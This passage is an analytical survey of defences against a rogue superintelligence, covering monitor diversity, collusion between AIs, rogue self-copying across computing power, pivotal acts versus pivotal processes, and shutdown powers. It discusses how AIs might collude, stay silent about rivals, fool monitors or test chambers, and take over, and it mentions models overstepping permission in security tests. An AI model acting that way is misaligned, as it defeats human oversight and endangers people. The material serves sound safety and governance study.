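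The laboratories in Bengio's proposal would share progress so that no rogue AI could outclass the others, but shared methods would tend to give their AIs the same blind spots. They could reduce this risk by sharing capabilities while keeping some of their training different, though the laboratory with the worst methods would then fall behind.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared models by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together, rather than by company name. If two models' answers compress much better together than separately, they share many patterns. Among 38 models, the pairs with the fewest shared patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs with the most. Differences in what the answers meant predicted almost nothing. The compression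 measure's link to correlated failure was modest, but it was in the same direction on all ten benchmarks.

They also borrow a distinction from ecology. Systems that do different jobs let a group do more, but systems can make up for one another's failures only if they do the same job and react differently to trouble. Drexler's planners, critics and agents mostly provide the first kind of diversity. He gets the second by assigning several different critics to each plan.

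The defenders' accuracy also depends on how they combine their views. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Letting any one monitor raise an alarm would keep a correct warning that a majority vote would discard, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each of 15 monitors independently flags 1 percent of harmless activity, together they flag 14 percent of it. Lone warnings are therefore most useful when people can check them easily, as with a report that an agent has copied itself to a particular server.

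Monitors may also be too lenient toward systems like themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade other models' answers. The graders favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model accepted 71 percent of a smaller Qwen's answers but only 67 percent of those from a Llama model that had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

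These studies all measure mistakes on tests, not goals. Two models that get the same legal question wrong won't necessarily turn against people together. The results are most relevant to whether one AI would notice what another was doing.

### Whether the AIs would side with one another

An AI might also notice a rogue system and not report it. For example, 20 systems much smarter than people might stay silent if each would gain more from dividing the world with the others than from exposing them. They could make such a deal even with different goals, as long as it left each better off than obeying people would. Restricting their communication might not prevent this if each could predict what the others would do.

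Christiano replies that early AIs will be too messy to understand one another by reading code, so they will have to judge each other by behavior, as people do. He adds that designers don't have to rely on the AIs' goals, because they can train a system to find convincing objections to other systems' proposals and keep the versions that do it best. The checks would fail only if the AIs were inclined to cooperate with one another and this kind of training could not produce working critics.

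But Christiano also accepts that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal might do well in training to preserve its influence. Such an AI could expose its rivals for years, then stop once a takeover became possible. Today's models have colluded in some experiments, but those results don't settle what superintelligent systems would do.

Drexler's precautions depend less on motives, since a system can't easily join a plot it doesn't know about. They are better suited to preparing for an attack than to fighting one, because they suit AIs that answer questions or design defenses, the kind he mainly has in mind. An AI that chases a rogue system across networks needs to remember what happened, understand the wider situation and communicate with its partners, and Drexler says these conditions make collusion easier.

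A few truly aligned systems could break up a conspiracy by reporting it. People would still have to tell an honest warning from a false one, and the conspirators could accuse the informer.

### A rogue AI that multiplies

Defenders who start with a large majority may not keep it. One commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that the most powerful AI can copy itself until it runs on most of the world's computing power. The same commenter argues that if developers fail at alignment, their AIs will all go wrong for the same reason. Another commenter expects AIs from different companies to have quite different values, which would at least make it harder for them to form one bloc.

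Every running copy of an AI needs chips, so the number of chips matters more than the number of AIs. If a rogue AI starts with 1 percent of the world's computing power and doubles its holdings every week by taking machines from others, it has 64 percent after six weeks. If defenders recover 40 percent of its machines at the end of each week, it grows by only 20 percent a week and needs about five months to reach half. If they recover more than half each week, its holdings shrink. The defenders' early majority gives them time, but they still have to recover machines faster than they lose them.

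A rogue AI might also take control of many defending AIs at once. Suppose 500 organizations protect themselves with AIs from four companies, in equal numbers. An attacker that secretly altered one company's next update would control the AIs defending 125 organizations, even if those organizations were independent of each other.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio rejects the argument that good AIs will win because there are more good people. An owner's good intentions don't guarantee a good AI, he writes, and a minority could prepare a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once. Human attackers hesitate to use such weapons because the disease might reach their own side, but that wouldn't deter a rogue AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

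### Getting the owners to act together

Bengio expects laws, regulators and treaties to take years, if not decades. His plan needs several governments to agree on money, rules and secrecy. He widened the appeal in December 2025, and *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) calls for managing the most powerful AI as a global public good.

Owners of computer systems can be slow to secure them even when they know how. Peterson and colleagues note that researchers had worked out most of the techniques for largely secure computer systems by the 1970s, but adopting them would mean rebuilding software worth trillions of dollars. They expect organizations to respond to a major breach by putting even more effort into familiar methods that don't work. They suggest gradually building secure systems alongside the old ones until the new systems can replace them, as some building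 codes require owners to strengthen a building against earthquakes when they renovate it. That could work well over decades, but a fast takeoff wouldn't allow that much time.

Owners could act quickly in an emergency only if they had agreed beforehand how many of them must approve a response. Suppose ten owners each have an AI examine the same suspicious event. Each AI has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmless event for a rogue AI and a 50 percent chance of recognizing a real one.

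| Who must raise the alarm | Response to a harmless event | Response to a real rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten independent AIs | 40% | 99.9% |
| Any two of ten independent AIs | 9% | 98.9% |
| All ten independent AIs | Almost never | 0.1% |
| Ten AIs that always agree, under any of these rules | 5% | 50% |

Requiring two alarms before responding prevents most false responses and still catches nearly all real attacks. Requiring all ten makes the defense useless and would let a single corrupted owner block a response. The two-alarm rule works this well only if the AIs judge independently. If all ten always agreed, they would miss half of the real attacks under any rule, and their unanimous verdict would make the owners overconfident.

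## The proposal for a single decisive act

In a pivotal act, one actor carries out the whole defense, so there is no need to wait for many owners to agree. In Yudkowsky's version, the first group to build a powerful aligned AI immediately uses it to prevent anyone else from building a misaligned one. The act has to come before a rogue superintelligence exists, so the group's opponents would be other companies and governments.

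### What counts as a pivotal act

*Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky's entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. In practice, this means an event that secures a good outcome or makes one far more likely. The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck. Most cards are harmless, a red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that ends in disaster. The game ends when the first ace is dealt. Changing the aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red would be pivotal. Raising the red share from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome but not pivotal, and dealing the cards 1 percent more slowly would not be pivotal either.

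By this standard, neither curing cancer nor proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would be a pivotal act, because companies would be as free to build dangerous AI as before. Yudkowsky wants a strict definition because people can connect almost any research to human survival through a long enough chain of causes and effects. For instance, someone could argue that self-driving trucks cause unemployment, which slows growth, which makes countries more hostile, which makes an arms race harder to prevent.

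Raemon complains in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that many people use "pivotal act" loosely, for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. According to one reply to the post, a delay counts only if someone has a plan for using the time. A six-year delay, for example, would count if a second plan reliably worked within six years.

Another critic would drop the term because it encourages people to look for heroic interventions. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe mainly through many layers of protection rather than one big rescue. A defender replied that we can't infer from a general rule about complex systems whether AI is an exception to it.

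### Why Yudkowsky thinks one is necessary

In a 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky estimated how long a pivotal act could wait. (Richard Ngo is another AI safety researcher.) At best, he thought, only a few groups would have AGI for somewhere between three months and two years. After that, too many would have it, and one of them would make it intelligent enough to destroy the world. His full argument, which he repeated in a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, has four steps:

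1. Aligning one AI doesn't stop another company from building a misaligned one months later.
2. Stopping every other company takes great power, more than people have now.
3. Any AI weak enough to be safe without alignment is too weak to provide that power.
4. So someone has to align a dangerously powerful AI well enough to use it for one drastic action.

In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading group can destroy the world, five other groups will be able to as well. If each of the five has an independent 20 percent chance of doing so, the chance that none does is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, however careful the leading group has been.

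Yudkowsky would accept an imperfectly aligned AI that carried out a pivotal act with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks nobody is on course to meet even this standard.

Step 2 is the most doubtful. Yudkowsky reasons that if people could stop dangerous AI without a superintelligence, they could do it now. But people may leave something undone because they haven't agreed to do it, even when they could. Governments could close the world's advanced chip factories this year if they all wanted to. They lack agreement, which weaker AI might help them reach, for example by producing clearer evidence of the danger.

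### Melting the world's AI chips

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train and run AI. An AI would design microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt every GPU on Earth. He says he doesn't want anyone to do this. The example illustrates roughly how much power a pivotal act needs and how politically unacceptable it would be. He has another act in mind that it would be easier to align an AI to carry out, but he doesn't name it, so nobody can check whether it has the same problems.

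The AI would have to invent the machines, make them work in every climate, ensure that they could distinguish a GPU from the electronics in a heart monitor, and make them stop. Yudkowsky himself calls this needlessly hard to align, because the machines would operate in an open world full of complications.

People could first test the machines in a sealed chamber, but a test on any practical scale would miss rare mistakes. If the machines wrongly attacked one device in a million, a test with 10,000 other devices would have only about a 1 percent chance of revealing the fault. The same machines, released among 10 billion devices, would destroy about 10,000 by mistake. A misaligned AI could also design the machines to behave well in the chamber and differently outside it.

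Inspecting the design might reveal such a trap. Yudkowsky doubts it, because if people could foresee everything a plan would do, the AI that made it would be weaker than they are in that field. Christiano replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it in almost every field. He is probably right about most engineering, but checking can still be slow. Reviewers needed about 45 minutes for each AI-written software patch, even though the patches were small changes to familiar kinds of software. An entirely new kind of self-copying machine might take years to understand, longer than Yudkowsky thinks the leading group would have.

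Even a flawless release might not be enough. In the comments on Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), an essay against such plans, one reader argues that every government would treat the company as an enemy and rebuild the chip factories. The reader says the company would have to defeat the world's armies and keep destroying new chips, which would make it a world government. Another commenter imagines long-lasting machines that destroy new GPUs as people make them. The first reader expects people to design chips that the machines don't recognize.

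The main attraction of a pivotal act is that aligning an AI for one limited task is supposed to be easier than aligning one to run the world. If the task requires permanent enforcement, that advantage largely disappears.

### Fast copies of human thinkers

Rob Bensinger, a longtime colleague of Yudkowsky's, suggests a less destructive act. An AI would help build emulations, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains, detailed enough to think as those people do. Thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers would then watch AI projects around the world and step in locally before any project became dangerous.

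Arbital has a similar example in which 50 emulated researchers work on alignment at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give each of them about 190 years to work in one week. The same speed would help with defense. The fastest attacker in CrowdStrike's figures moved to a second machine in 27 seconds, which would feel like 75 hours to an emulated analyst. Emulated people would therefore be fast enough to respond, although a superintelligence might still plan better than they do.

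To make this possible, the AI would have to scan a brain in extreme detail, work out which details matter, and design computers that could run the result. In Arbital's example, the AI can build molecular machinery but is not allowed to model human minds in detail, which should make it harder to manipulate people. It would therefore have to develop the method without running test simulations of whole human brains. One commenter on Critch's essay suspects that any AI good enough at neuroscience to do this would have very general abilities, and so would be dangerous anyway.

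People could check this plan in stages. Another commenter suggests that the AI build only the scanning system. People would then use it without the AI, first on tissue, then on increasingly complex animals, and finally on themselves. They could test whether an emulated mouse remembered its maze, and ask an emulated person questions that only the original could answer. A failed attempt would harm the emulation, which is a serious matter if it can suffer, but would not endanger the world.

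Checking the emulations would get harder once they were running at full speed. A copy that resembled the original on its first day might think very differently after the 190 years it would experience that week, and no ordinary person could supervise it during that time. Stepping in locally could also mean breaking into a company's computers or buildings, so the plan would still use force, though much less of it.

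Ngo proposed a gentler pivotal act, in which AI makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky considered this more dangerous than designing tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. Ngo thought an AI trained only to solve intellectual problems might become far better than people at mathematics without wanting anything in the outside world. Yudkowsky answered that the skills behind difficult proofs are closer to the skills for manipulating people than they appear.

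AI's progress in mathematics since then fits Ngo's view somewhat better. But a computer can check a proof line by line, and nobody has a comparable way to check whether a method will align a superintelligence.

### Christiano's objections

Christiano thinks no single action has to be pivotal. Aligned AI can reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, by convincingly demonstrating what misaligned AI could do, and by taking the easy gains that a misaligned AI would need to grow explosively. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent a year. If these measures cut it in turn by a half, a third and a quarter, it falls to 5 percent a year.

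That is a large improvement, but a risk of 5 percent a year adds up to about 64 percent over 20 years. Raemon makes a related point in defense of the term, saying that many plans sound helpful but wouldn't end the period of acute danger, even in combination. So Christiano's measures have to keep reducing the risk every year. They might, since better alignment methods can help people find still better ones. Christiano also expects AI to speed up alignment research greatly by the time it can double the pace of AI research overall.

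Yudkowsky's examples often give a company a decisive strategic advantage, which it uses for something limited, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano's other main objection is that the same advantage would let the company dictate a new world order, so governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be to prepare such a takeover in secret and how forcefully governments would respond. If they learned of the plan early, they could seize the company before its AI was ready.

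One defender answers that a pivotal act doesn't have to anger governments, since an AI could change people's minds with propaganda instead, but admits that this isn't realistic. It would also be little better, because it would give the company control over the public without their knowledge.

Christiano thinks the world may well respond badly to AI even if everyone agrees on the danger, and the COVID-19 pandemic made him more pessimistic. But he puts the chance that governments will restrict AI well above Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's chance of survival. If he is right, someone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment should put more effort into politics. Relying on a pivotal act makes sense only for someone who is even more certain that politics will fail than that alignment will.

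### The effects of planning one

Critch objects that a company would do harm just by planning to shut down every other AGI project by force, whether through hacking, tiny robots, media campaigns or threats. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, who would work badly with outsiders and come to distrust one another as the team grew. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them. Critch has also said that a chief executive would have to wonder whether such employees might steal the AI to serve their own idea of the greater good.

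Rivals would react too, since word of the plan would spread as staff moved between companies. They would fear for their property and even their safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* reports no such plan at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, but Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted AI companies to have one.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic weapons that don't use nuclear explosions, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to do so. A company with alarming new capabilities could show them to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. He would rather have many institutions each carry out part of the change.

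John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that demonstrations would persuade governments. Scientists have long known that making viruses more dangerous in the laboratory is risky and have plenty of ideas for regulating it, yet the world has not banned it. AI is harder to understand than this research and far more profitable. Wentworth thinks aiming for an act by one group makes success many times more likely, even allowing for how others would react. Yudkowsky called Critch's emergency weapons obviously impossible in practice and challenged him to get the virus research banned first.

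Critch replied that they were comparing the acts alone and ignoring the harm that years of preparation would do. Neither side has measured that harm. Another commenter doubts that it matters much, because companies already have so many reasons to race.

Wentworth later conceded that he had been somewhat too pessimistic, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI research over the following year. Events in 2026 fit that view. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* quotes Congressman Lieu citing the Hugging Face incident as a reason for the AI Kill Switch Act, so a demonstration of danger helped move at least one outsider to act. But the bill's largest fine, about $20 million a day, would cost a leading company less than taking its model offline.

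Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that AI workers have also asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes two obstacles to a slowdown: about 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead.

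### Whether people should discuss pivotal acts at all

Bensinger worries that criticism like Critch's will make pivotal acts a taboo subject. Even if there is only a 10 percent chance that humanity will need one, he argues, respectable people who refuse to discuss the idea give up on survival in those cases. He compares this to the US drug regulator's restrictions on COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm from faulty tests but allowed the virus to do far more harm. He also fears that a careful company will act rashly if it first considers a pivotal act when it has only months left.

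Researchers outside AI companies could study which decisive acts might work and what could go wrong without frightening competitors much. Planning an act inside a company is harder to justify because it could make rivals race. If planning raised the chance of survival by 20 percentage points in the 10 percent of cases where an act was needed, but lowered it by 3 points in the other 90 percent, the average gain would be 2 points and the average loss 2.7. If the loss in those other cases were only 2 points, planning would come out slightly ahead. Whether a company should plan an act therefore depends on numbers that nobody knows.

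Another commenter suggests a compromise in which no company should set out to perform a pivotal act, but well-meaning people who find themselves able to perform one should do it. The commenter treats the chance that their AI is misaligned as an ordinary risk to weigh against the benefits of acting, and asks whether teams would be biased in judging it. Even unbiased teams would have a problem, because the most confident team would act first. If ten companies each had a misaligned AI and an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking it for an aligned one, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one of them acted.

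### How the argument looks in 2026

In spring 2026, a reviewer who is not an alignment researcher checked how well Yudkowsky's whole list had held up. The reviewer still agreed with most of the points but thought Christiano had better predicted the years since. Christiano had expected AI to do impressive technical work by learning small tasks with quick feedback and combining them in large projects alongside people. Companies now train and use AI in much this way. This weakens step 3, because people can check many of the pieces, and useful work doesn't have to come from one AI carrying out one enormous plan.

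The reviewer also thinks the term "pivotal act" leads people to overestimate how powerful an AI must be before it can help. An AI that persuades legislators of the danger needs much less power than one that melts every chip. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI with the skills people want readily gains unwanted ones too. The reviewer replies that companies spend billions training models on particular tasks, and that the models improve fastest at those tasks. Some readers objected that models still tend to improve at everything from one generation to the next, and that the tasks companies train them on hardest, such as programming, are among the riskiest.

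Another objection is that the list mostly concerns AI more powerful than today's. The danger might stay near zero through several generations of models and then rise steeply, so a record of gradual, manageable progress would give little warning. The reviewer replies that Yudkowsky rarely specifies how powerful an AI has to be before his arguments apply, which makes them hard to test.

The reviewer was reassured by how readily current models accept new instructions mid-task. But the review came before the summer's disclosures that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Those models weren't resisting correction, but a tendency to assume they had permission would be disastrous in an AI sent to destroy other people's chips.

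Yudkowsky's own position may have changed the argument most. In his 2022 list, he denied that people could simply decide not to build AGI, because even if every powerful actor paused, this would only postpone the danger unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. The reviewer cites his later book with Nate Soares as evidence that governments could enforce such a halt. A treaty that lasted long enough would meet his definition of a pivotal outcome without any superintelligence, so step 4 would no longer follow from step 2.

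A pivotal act by AI would need an aligned superintelligence, or something close to one, and nobody knows how to build one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying, "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A company that attempted a pivotal act without such a plan could release the kind of misaligned AI it was trying to stop.

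## Pivotal processes, and whether one can work after a misaligned superintelligence exists

Critch objects to one company planning to change the world by force, but he still thinks the world has to change. His *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) defines a pivotal outcome as a change that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. That outcome can come from a pivotal act, which a company, government or AI carries out alone, or from a pivotal process, in which many institutions each carry out part of the change.

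Critch's example of an outcome is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters can shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. If a pivotal process built this system, one company might design the emitters, governments might install them in their own territory, and thousands of firms might secure their own software. Critch asks readers to assume that the system would be enough, without claiming that it would, so that they can compare ways of building it.

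### Why Critch prefers a process

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody has found an action weak enough to be safe that would still stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky concludes that someone must use a powerful AI for something drastic, while Critch concludes that no single actor should try.

He calls a process safer because it changes the world piece by piece. Suppose ten countries install emitters one after another, and a fault makes the emitters destroy hospital equipment. The first country discovers the fault, and the other nine can correct the design. If one company had switched on every emitter at once, all ten countries would have lost equipment. But with gradual installation, a rogue AI can keep running in the remaining countries until the last one installs its emitters.

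Critch also calls a pivotal process easier than a pivotal act, because planning an act would make recruiting harder and alarm rivals. But this only makes a process easier than a secret takeover, which would be very hard. He says a process would still require solving a great many coordination problems, and he doesn't predict that humanity will solve them. Chatham House (2026), a London research institute, doubts that better summits or clearer principles can solve them, because the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation.

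### What the immune system would require

Yudkowsky answered that the example sounds gentle only because it is vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

The criticism of the example is fair. A working immune system requires knowing what is running in every country and being able to disable equipment when its owner objects. But force that many governments authorize under published rules is different from force that a company prepares in secret, even if the devices are the same. Yudkowsky's side has since drafted processes of this kind. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of his book with Nate Soares, would deny AI chips to countries that stay outside and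 has an article on "Protective Actions". In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would disrupt other countries' work on superintelligence if necessary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. These drafts avoid the vagueness he complained about, since they specify the monitoring and are open about the use of force.

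It is less clear that anyone could build the detector. In the comments on Critch's post, an engineer sketched a system that would be hard to hack. Many computers inspect network traffic, and each can send only short encrypted alerts in a fixed format to a supervising machine with no internet connection. Each computer also sends a regular signal, perhaps 100 times a second, so that the supervising machine can immediately detect when an attacker has crashed one. A person reviews every alert before anything fires. An attacker who took over one of the inspecting computers could suppress its alerts or send false ones, but could do little else.

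The engineer pointed out that the system could fail without anyone hacking it if it didn't recognize the rogue AI. Another commenter said that an imprecise detector would either shut down everything or miss the AI, depending on how sensitive it is. A precise detector would have to be right from the start or need constant updates, and a rogue AI could attack the people who write them.

Human review also limits how much the system can cover. If the system wrongly flags one harmless site in 100,000 each day, watching 10,000 data centers produces one false alarm every ten days, which people can investigate properly, but watching a billion personal devices produces 10,000 a day. The emitters make each mistake more dangerous. The engineer suspected that a non-nuclear emitter would in practice be a missile with a small explosive charge, so firing one at a suspected AI in China or Russia would look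 like an attack on that country.

### Extra steps and extra layers

Bensinger welcomed pivotal processes as an option but didn't want them to be the only option people considered. He expected that something local and sudden would be necessary, and that involving many participants would hide a plan's flaws and slow it to the speed of a committee. He also distinguished between a plan that is safer because it is less likely to cause a disaster and one that is safer because it is less likely to be followed by a disaster. Rules that make a careful company check every step with ten governments make that company less likely to cause a disaster, but they don't make the world safer if a careless company finishes its own AI in the meantime.

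Bensinger favors slowing the whole field today, if people can do it without hostility, but opposes slowing a careful project once it is building AGI. He expects AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless a pivotal act or process is complete by then. So he could support a treaty that slowed everyone for ten years and still oppose a review board that delayed the leading project by six months while it was building AGI.

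Others replied that people make complex systems safe mainly through many layered changes. One commenter complained that talk of pivotal acts excludes useful small shifts, such as a measure with an 80 percent chance of getting 20 percent of AI developers to take safety seriously each year. If that means 20 percent of those who don't yet, an average of 42 percent of the initially unpersuaded developers would remain so after five years and 17 percent after ten. That would be a large change without a decisive event, though it might still be inadequate if one careless developer is enough to end the world.

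Adding parts to the immune system helps if they are layers, but not if they are steps that must all succeed. Securing software, checking who rents computers and guarding power plants are layers, and each helps even if the others fail. Detecting the AI, agreeing that it is rogue and firing the emitter are steps. Bensinger's objection is strongest against the steps, which are the parts that have to work after a rogue AI exists.

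The two sides were closer than their tone suggested. Bensinger gave a pivotal process about a 2 to 5 percent chance of being how humanity survives, and the commenter gave a planned pivotal act about the same chance. A third participant thought the choice hardly mattered, because a company with an aligned AI would ask it which route was better. Someone answered that a process might succeed by preventing anyone from building such an AI, either permanently or until researchers have solved alignment.

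The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy prefers the term "AI defense system". She shares some of the dislike for "pivotal act", which brings in assumptions and tends to start political arguments. Her term leaves open whether one actor or many would build the system and what form it would take. But she does assume the system would use aligned AI, and she thinks alignment research has to produce an AI capable enough for the job. She also points out that pivotal acts make more sense in a fast takeoff, when one actor is likely to have a transformative AI before anyone else is close. Critics of pivotal acts tend to assume a slow takeoff with many actors, so the two sides often propose remedies for different situations.

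### Measures that only prevent

The debate over Critch's post was mostly about stopping people from building a misaligned superintelligence. If one already exists, whether a pivotal process can work depends on when each part of it can act.

Limits on training can only prevent a misaligned superintelligence from being built. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would cover models weaker than today's best. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if it took effect now, but that the political will doesn't exist. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months, and that a joint pause with China, without enforcement in other countries, might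 gain perhaps a couple of years.

Governments are discussing much looser limits. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva, suggests that both countries could accept a threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 operations for defining the most powerful systems. That is 100 to 1,000 times the limit in the proposed ban, and systems above it would face special rules rather than be illegal.

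None of this constrains an AI that someone has already trained. Barnett and colleagues note that governments would then have to control where models run instead of how people train them. Norms among AI companies have the same limitation, because a rogue AI has no reason to follow them. Training limits would still reduce the chance that a second rogue AI appears while people are fighting the first.

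Halting chip production is a partial exception, because a rogue AI needs chips to grow. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on new AI chips that rival states could easily verify, since only a few dozen factories make the most advanced ones. They cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, it would grow by less than 2 percent during a five-day takeover, so stopping production would be pointless. Over six months, it would grow by about 78 percent. But most of the new chips might have gone to the defenders, so a halt could also weaken them.

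Once a misaligned superintelligence exists, a treaty's inspections may be more useful than its limits. To enforce the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, governments would locate existing chips through shipping records, electricity use, informants and surprise visits. Officials who already had a list of those locations would know which buildings to check first.

### Measures that must be ready beforehand

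*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should build an "Off Switch" even if they don't agree that they will ever need it. The term refers to the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand. Some of those means would also help against a rogue AI that was still running on known machines.

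Officials need a warning to use these measures in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends a method from intelligence work, in which analysts list the signs that would precede a threat and watch for them. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain that before officials order a shutdown, they must know where the trouble comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, which take longer to coordinate.

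Few governments are ready to do this. In November 2026, California released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reported on November 23 that neither this plan nor the proposals in Congress had become law. Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) finds it unclear who would give such an order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. China has gone further, at least formally, by listing AI security in its national emergency plan of February 2025. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, calls this the first national preparation for AI incidents. In Britain, a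 think tank report described by TIME warns that the government lacks the necessary emergency powers.

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) suggests a global "soft pause" button. His goal, as quoted by Windows Central, is to be able to cut the world's computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it keep running only if several international bodies sign an approval each week.

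A soft pause would be a good way to gain time before a superintelligence exists, but it could backfire afterward. Suppose a rogue AI holds 1 percent of the world's computing power on ordinary computers that the pause doesn't cover, while defenders hold the other 99 percent on approved hardware. If the pause cuts the defenders' computing power by 99 percent, they are left with 0.99 percent of the original world total and lose their entire lead. The pause helps only if the rogue AI depends on the hardware being switched off.

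### Measures that could start afterward

Some steps need little preparation. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a rogue AI through its internet addresses, tightening identity checks at banks, cloud companies and online job sites, and asking the public not to cooperate with it. Their "Last-minute Wake-up" plan assumes that leaders do little until AI has caused serious harm. Governments would deal with the emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring of computing power.

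A crisis may produce agreements that were impossible before it. Chatham House thinks an AI disaster could open a narrow window for quick progress. Within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, countries adopted a convention on reporting such accidents. They could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published. Chatham House recommends that governments likewise draft AI agreements now, so that leaders don't have to negotiate from scratch in a crisis.

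Companies and countries have also worked together against software that was already spreading. In late 2008 a worm called Conficker began to infect Windows computers, eventually millions of them. Every day the infected machines generated 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. Microsoft, security companies and the organizations that manage internet addresses formed a group to register or block those addresses before the worm's makers could use them. The makers then raised the number to 50,000 a day, spread across the domains of more than 100 countries, and the group persuaded most of those countries to help. The group largely kept the makers from using the infected machines, but many machines stayed infected for years.

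The response to Conficker shows that a process can begin after the threat appears and adapt to an opponent's countermove. However, the worm's code contained its makers' next move weeks before it took effect, so the defenders knew which addresses to block. A superintelligence would presumably be more careful not to reveal its plans.

### Takeovers of different lengths

The time available runs from the first sign that monitors could notice to the point at which people can no longer stop the AI. A fast takeoff makes this period more likely to be short but doesn't guarantee it, since an AI that became superintelligent in a week might still need a year to build factories. The period could also be short after a slow takeoff, if the AI prepared in secret and then finished in an afternoon.

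| Part of the process | Takeover lasting days | Takeover lasting months | Takeover lasting years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limits, chip limits and norms | No effect on the existing AI | Make a second rogue AI less likely | Also limit how many new chips the AI can get |
| Monitoring, shutdown powers and agreed authority | Help only if they work almost automatically | Help most, if the AI still depends on known hardware | Help if people keep updating them |
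| Measures begun afterward | Too late | May work if drafts and contacts already exist | Allow treaties, new hardware and rebuilt networks |

In a takeover lasting five days, even strict reporting rules would use up much of the time. California's panel would shorten the deadline for reporting most safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, with 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). If a company refuses to act, Colgan and colleagues think a shutdown could realistically be forced only through the courts, which would take longer. Buterin's chips would run for an average of three and a half days after the international bodies stopped signing. Daily approvals would cut that to 12 hours, but missed signatures would then shut down the world's data centers more often.

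So a process can win such a contest only if people have made the decisions beforehand. Officials would have to agree in advance which signs justify switching off which data centers, and the equipment would have to respond at once. This could stop a misaligned AI without an equally capable one, if monitors noticed it while it was still on known hardware. If the AI had already spread or made the monitors report that nothing was wrong, the process would need a defending AI with permission to act. Without an earlier agreement on who controls that AI, whichever company or government had the strongest one would probably use it alone, which would be something like a pivotal act even if no one had planned it.

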